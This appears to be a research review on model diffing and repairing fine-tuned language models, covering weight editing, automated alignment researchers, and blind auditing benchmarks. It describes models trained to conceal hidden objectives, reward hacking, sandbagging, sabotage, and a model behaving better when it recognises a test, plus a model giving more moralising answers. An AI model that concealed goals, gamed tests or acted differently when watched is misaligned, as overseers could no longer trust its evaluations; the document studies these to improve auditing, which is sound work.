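The second is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. At each training step, it removes the unwanted concept from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · u) × u

where u is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The model has to learn the new task without using that direction. The ablation ends when training does, and the finished model runs normally.

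They tested the method on three tasks. On emergent misalignment, it cut the number of misaligned replies to about a tenth without changing the training data or lowering performance on the task the data taught. They found their directions with SAEs and with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A developer can apply either to the difference between the old and new models' activations. The repair needs one faulty training run to find the directions and another to ablate them, so it takes about as much compute as removing one suspected dataset and retraining. It's most useful when the same data cause the harm and teach the new skill, because removing them would also remove the skill.

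Concept ablation can prevent a model from learning something unwanted, but it can't rebuild a skill that an earlier run destroyed. It might protect a skill if the developer ablated the skill's own directions during fine-tuning. Ablation removes these directions from the activations, so the loss has no gradient along them at that layer, and later layers aren't trained to use them differently. This is worth testing, but changes elsewhere in the network could still damage the skill, and the published tests concern unwanted concepts.

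### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post describing how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its weights directly. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open language model that often repeated the same reasoning until it reached its token limit. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post, 85 of 96 initial answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

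Astra could read and change the model's weights in a Python environment, and test the model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a direction that layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and weakened that direction without gradient descent by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
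| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following checkable instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the model finishing more of its answers in time, as the last row shows. Before the edit, it finished only about 7% of its MATH-500 answers, so it could hardly have scored much higher. Afterwards, it finished about 67% and got 48% right, using mathematical ability that it already had.

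A test on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, supports this. Astra's best attempt raised the model's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian report, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault that an edit could remove. This fits the idea that a single direction can control a habit more easily than a skill.

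Astra used the faulty model's internals to repair it but did not compare it with an earlier version, so the repair involved no model diffing. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes another MIT experiment that comes closer to diffing. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could when allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

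There are good reasons not to expect this from every model and every fault. Ahmed warns that an editor can raise a benchmark score by trying many edits, without understanding the weights. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. It recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found which outputs belonged together. When he changed the order of the outputs, it still found the groups but misnamed every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it remembered the usual order. He tested only whether a model can read weights, and he used a different model from the MIT team, so his results don't refute theirs. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford quoted by the Hindustan Times, thinks Astra's ability probably depends on training on earlier experiments by people. The newspaper adds that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

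Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five other models on 42 tasks of this kind. Their score for a repair is a useful way to count its costs:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × compute used)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves, and the damage is the drop on unrelated tests. Edit size and compute are fractions of the amounts allowed. A repair that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers scores on unrelated tests by 10% gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, before the smaller penalties for edit size and compute.

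No model's repair of a language model came close to one fitted with gradients. Average scores on the repair tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.57. Four of these tasks concerned reasoning loops, and of the four models that attempted them, only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored above zero on any. The rules heavily limited access to the running model and counted suspicious runs as zero until someone had reviewed them. Astra was not among the five models tested, so the benchmark doesn't show whether it could repeat its success.

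In another set of tasks, language models read a model's weights to judge whether a missing skill was blocked or had never been there, which a developer also needs to know before attempting a repair. All three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. Testing the model with other prompts or brief relearning is therefore still a better way to find out.

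Weight editing may work better when worked examples in the prompt bring the skill back. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had frontier models write the effect of such examples into a weaker model's weights. In most runs, the frontier model measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, then edited the weights to produce the same shift without the examples. The edited models matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on the same examples, usually with no change in perplexity. They did worse when the wording changed, and some edits depended on the format of the prompt. A developer who repairs a model this way should test it on reworded questions.

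### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a method for repairing models mainly by trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

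Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then tested the resulting model on three to five benchmarks for the fault and measured the share of the possible improvement achieved on each. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score well. Other agents could see the scores and build on the best ideas.

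The best method for each fault also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

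The agents made little use of the models' internals. For jailbreaks, their methods combined safety training with edits to the direction that controls refusal. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference tuning. Across all ten faults, 74% of the methods used text that the target model had written. The agents received test scores as feedback between attempts, so their search didn't depend on knowing what had changed inside the model.

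The repairs may have caused new regressions. The agents had to preserve performance on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, but the check rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 IFEval questions, a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the GSM8K score fell by 10 points after the repair for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in performance but doesn't show that the skills are unchanged.

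If these changes were only noise, all ten IFEval scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The ten cases aren't fully independent, since they share five models and one set of questions, but a real loss seems likely. McNemar's test on the individual answers would be more sensitive than comparing two intervals.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, which could change only the training data, repaired an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of roughly 2,400 examples raised the checkpoint's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A developer can therefore find useful training data by testing many candidates, without tracing the fault to the original data.

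This approach needs a benchmark or an audit that measures the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore list new and rare faults as a problem, because the agents would have no score to improve. Anthropic did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who plans more training should repeat the tests afterward, both for the original fault and for the skills that the repair may have weakened.

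## What access to internals has added in blind tests and in developers' practice

Anthropic's automated researchers repaired ten kinds of bad behaviour while making little use of the models' internals. Reading internals takes time and compute, but it could add to the developer's other tools in three ways:

- Discovery: it reveals a change that no evaluation covered.
- Diagnosis: it identifies the cause of a change sooner or more cheaply than retraining would.
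- Repair: it leads to a repair that still works on new data.

Access to internals should be judged against what an investigator with the same time and skill could find from outputs and scores alone. A finding from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds little if someone reading the outputs would have reached it just as quickly. Blind tests are the best way to make this comparison, because the testers know the answer and the investigators don't.

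### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal that objective. They then challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

A single game with four teams can't show how much each tool contributes, because teams differ in skill and can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of the game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their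 findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Anthropic considers interpretability and semantic search key to winning this game. Semantic search finds training documents by their meaning. In one example, the interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. That is reasonable evidence that access to internals can help an agent discover such behaviors. But semantic search works on training data, which a developer already has. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may overstate how well the agent would do on other models.

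### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They fine-tuned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using only examples of good concealment for half of them and a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions, for the rest.

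An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers measured how much each extra tool helped:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it uses | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
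| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, many prompts | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, many prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, many prompts | Outputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | Outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

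In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote and ran a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from trying many prompts.

The five tools that used internals were an SAE, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into predicted words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Without KTO, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, and changed it by less than a point on models trained on conversations. With KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on conversations. The four groups are the same size, so the tools made almost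 no difference on average over all 56 models.

That average includes honesty steering, which misled the agent by making the models output false admissions of faults. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But a tool with no effect would do at least that well about 40% of the time if the result for each behaviour were a coin toss.

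SAEs helped little overall but made a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the output tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internals tools helped the agent find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

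The agent also failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person who knew the training data, might have made better use of the same latents.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the internals tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles read activations on 50 generic prompts, while the best output tools had a helper to write prompts suited to the investigation. None of the 13 set-ups compared the model with the original Llama, so AuditBench does not test model diffing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports the nearest blind test of diffing. Activation differences helped an agent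 considerably in that test, but narrow training had made them unusually easy to read.

### When a model's own account is enough

Internals may be more useful when a model doesn't reveal the reasons for its answers. *Pando* (2026) tests this with planted decision rules, varying whether the model explains its answers faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. Every method works from the same set of questions and answers, so none gains an advantage from asking more questions. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every internals method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution, a family of methods that includes Dupre la Tour and Mossing's, helped, but most other internals methods failed.

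*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in models that answer clinical questions, and had an agent look for them. Each use of an interpretability tool counted as two of the agent's turns. The paper also measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias when the model gave the biased answer. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the agent's success when it could use only outputs, so biases that the models mentioned more often were generally easier to find without access to internals.

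When a model has lost arithmetic ability, its written working usually shows the mistakes but doesn't explain what changed. Regressions therefore probably resemble the cases without an explanation, where access to internals is more likely to help. *Pando*'s result also suggests using methods that measure an effect on the answer.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to read from activations than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on natural behaviours, including simple failures of skill. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program with a function randomNum(max, min). It claimed in 26 of 30 replies that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to 1 of 30 replies. The model had relied on the names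 instead of following the calculation.

An automated program found thousands of such cases:

1. It collected 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A language model read the replies and picked out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.
4. A separate model judged whether these experiments supported the agent's explanation.

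The researchers used the results to test interpretability tools. A second agent read the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Some agents could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times.

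None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The agents did use the tools' readings. In the randomNum case, it helped that the natural language autoencoder's reading described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max". In other cases, the readings left out what mattered or misled the agent. The readings usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but for claims that turned out to be true, the autoencoder's readings described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time.

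This is fairly strong evidence that reading one model's activations adds little to the diagnosis of simple faults, but weaker evidence about model diffing. The agents had no earlier version of the model to compare, and they could not use steering or activation patching, which test causes directly. The researchers excluded these methods because an agent that could intervene might rerun the experiment it was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations.

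The program itself may be more useful to a developer than any of the three tools. It only needs to sample a model's replies, and each investigation costs $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. If a developer ran it on the questions that a fine-tuned model now gets wrong, it could show which parts of the wording trigger the failures, but it would not identify the training data responsible.

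### No test plants a lost skill

These blind tests all concern dispositions, biases, decision rules or natural quirks, and none tests whether investigators can find a skill that fine-tuning has damaged. The closest is a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Investigators had 240 person-hours to find models trained to underperform on tasks they could still do, and could not do so reliably.

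None of the tests requires a repair either, or compares the compute needed for diagnosis with the compute needed for retraining. To test both, researchers could fine-tune several copies of a model so that each lost a skill for a known reason, such as one harmful dataset, too high a learning rate or a mismatched chat template. One group of investigators would get the scores, the outputs and a fixed amount of compute for retraining. A second group would get the same, plus activations from the original and fine-tuned models, but analysing them would use some of its compute. The researchers would then compare how much compute each group needed to identify the right cause and repair the model, and would test the repairs on new questions.

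### What Anthropic reports in its system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a diff between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. The researchers ran both on several sets of prompts and ranked SAE latents by how much their average activation had changed.

On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the latents that grew the most were related to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. The model's replies were already evidence of this, since on one set of 100 prompts the final model called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time. But they couldn't show whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

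To find out, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions related to fiction and testing. On those 100 prompts, the unsteered model never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the directions made the model say less often that it was being tested. The directions with the largest effect on misbehaviour raised it to 8% or 9%, and most of the others raised it to between 1% and 5% or not at all. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength caused no misbehaviour. On another test the increase was a few percentage points, and on a third there was none.

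This is the best example here of internals adding to what a developer learned from outputs. The diff supplied some of the steering directions, and steering tested a cause that rewriting the prompts could have tested only indirectly. The case concerned the reliability of a safety evaluation, and Anthropic can't yet explain how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. Natural variation in these latents explained only a small part of why the model behaved well on some prompts and badly on others.

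Other results from the same diff were less informative. On ordinary chat prompts, the latents that grew most mainly represented formatting, such as the colon after "Human". On a sycophancy test, latents for factual explanation grew, consistent with evaluations that had already shown less sycophancy. Among the latents that weakened, one for an AI's self-reflection fell most on prompts asking for opinions. Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to reflect on questions about itself, a possible unplanned loss of the kind a developer might look for.

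The researchers also used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

The formula gives the new model at α = 0 and the old one at α = −1. Suppose training has made a certain reply 100 times more likely, from one in a million to one in 10,000. At α = 1, the formula multiplies the odds by roughly another 100, so the reply appears about once in 100 attempts and a tester has a fair chance of seeing it. In Anthropic's comparison, the amplified model was noticeably blunter with users who had their facts wrong, probably as a side effect of training against sycophancy. Testers can use this method to find changes without interpreting activations.

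Later system cards continue the practice. In assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another and the output) and SAE latents as practical tools. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported several small declines from Sonnet 4.6 on its behavioural metrics. The new model was somewhat easier to manipulate through harmful system prompts or by writing the start of its reply for it, and it gave discouraging or moralising answers slightly more often.

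Anthropic has also tested its full audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained in concealment. The result supports the audit as a whole but doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

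Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, acknowledge this gap. Most system card case studies that use internals don't include an investigator who reads only the transcripts, so it's generally impossible to tell how much the tools added. Marking which conclusions came only from the internals would be an easy improvement. These case studies were all safety audits, so they provide little evidence about debugging skills.

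### What each method costs

The compute and staff time needed for diagnosis depend heavily on how long the fine-tuning took. The figures below are for models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The compute figures come from published times and some arithmetic, and the staff times are rough guesses.

| Method | Compute | Staff time | What the developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output diff on 1,000 prompts | Less than $100 in model calls | 3 hours to check 20 hypotheses | How the replies changed |
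| Crosscoder | 65 to 78 GPU-hours | 17 hours to read 200 latents, before any steering | Which features may have changed |
| One data ablation | 13 GPU-hours | 1 hour to set up and read the scores | Whether the removed data contributed |

The output diff follows Kempf and colleagues' design. Assume that a prompt, two replies and the instructions total 1,500 tokens, and that the model writes 200 tokens about each pair. At Claude Opus prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the first pass costs about $12.50. Checking 20 hypotheses, each on 500 further prompts, adds about $75 in total. A cheaper model could reduce these costs considerably, since Karvonen and colleagues got successful investigations from one at less than a tenth of the price.

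The crosscoder figure is scaled up to 8 billion parameters from Minder and colleagues' 26 GPU-hours for a 2-billion-parameter pair, and the ablation figure comes from Princeton NLP's training time for Gemma 2 9B. By these estimates, one crosscoder takes as much compute as five or six retraining runs, while repeatedly halving the set of suspect data sources finds a single harmful one among 12 in about four runs. For a short preference-tuning stage, retraining therefore takes less compute to find the data responsible. The crosscoder also requires people to spend time reading its latents.

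Diffing is easier to justify after a long training stage, such as SmolLM3's supervised one. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running a model, so repeating that stage would take over 100 times as much computation as running two models of that size over 100 million tokens to collect activations for a crosscoder. A diff that made one repeat run unnecessary would save much more computation than it used. If the developer already has a suitable SAE, they can rank its latents, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, without training a crosscoder.

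### Safety work or capability work

The same tools can expose a hidden disposition or recover a lost skill, so people can reasonably disagree about whether better diffing mainly makes AI safer or more capable. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) sketches an example of the second use, in which a model diagnoses a coughing patient with a lung infection, although a long flight and jet lag would explain the symptoms better. An agent finds that the SAE latents for lung infection are strongly active and those for air travel are inactive, then steers the latents so that the model handles similar cases better.

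Those who see model diffing mainly as capability work can also point out that companies have a strong commercial incentive to use any reliable method of restoring lost skills. GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model shows how valuable such a repair might be.

The argument for using model diffing on safety rather than skills is that developers already have good ways to diagnose and repair lost skills. A lost skill usually shows up in a score, which developers can use to compare training runs, try repairs and keep the best result. A hidden disposition may have no score, and the model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Outputs are least reliable as evidence in that situation, and internals helped with it in Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer's diffs described above were all done for safety audits, which fits this argument.

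The safety and capability benefits also overlap in practice. Yan and colleagues found that refusals and mathematics depend on some of the same neurons, so protecting those neurons during mathematics training might preserve the refusals and make the training more attractive to a company. A developer who can remove a dangerous tendency without losing skills also has less reason to leave it in place. So far, the benefit to capabilities is mostly potential, because nobody in these studies used a diff to restore a skill that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged.
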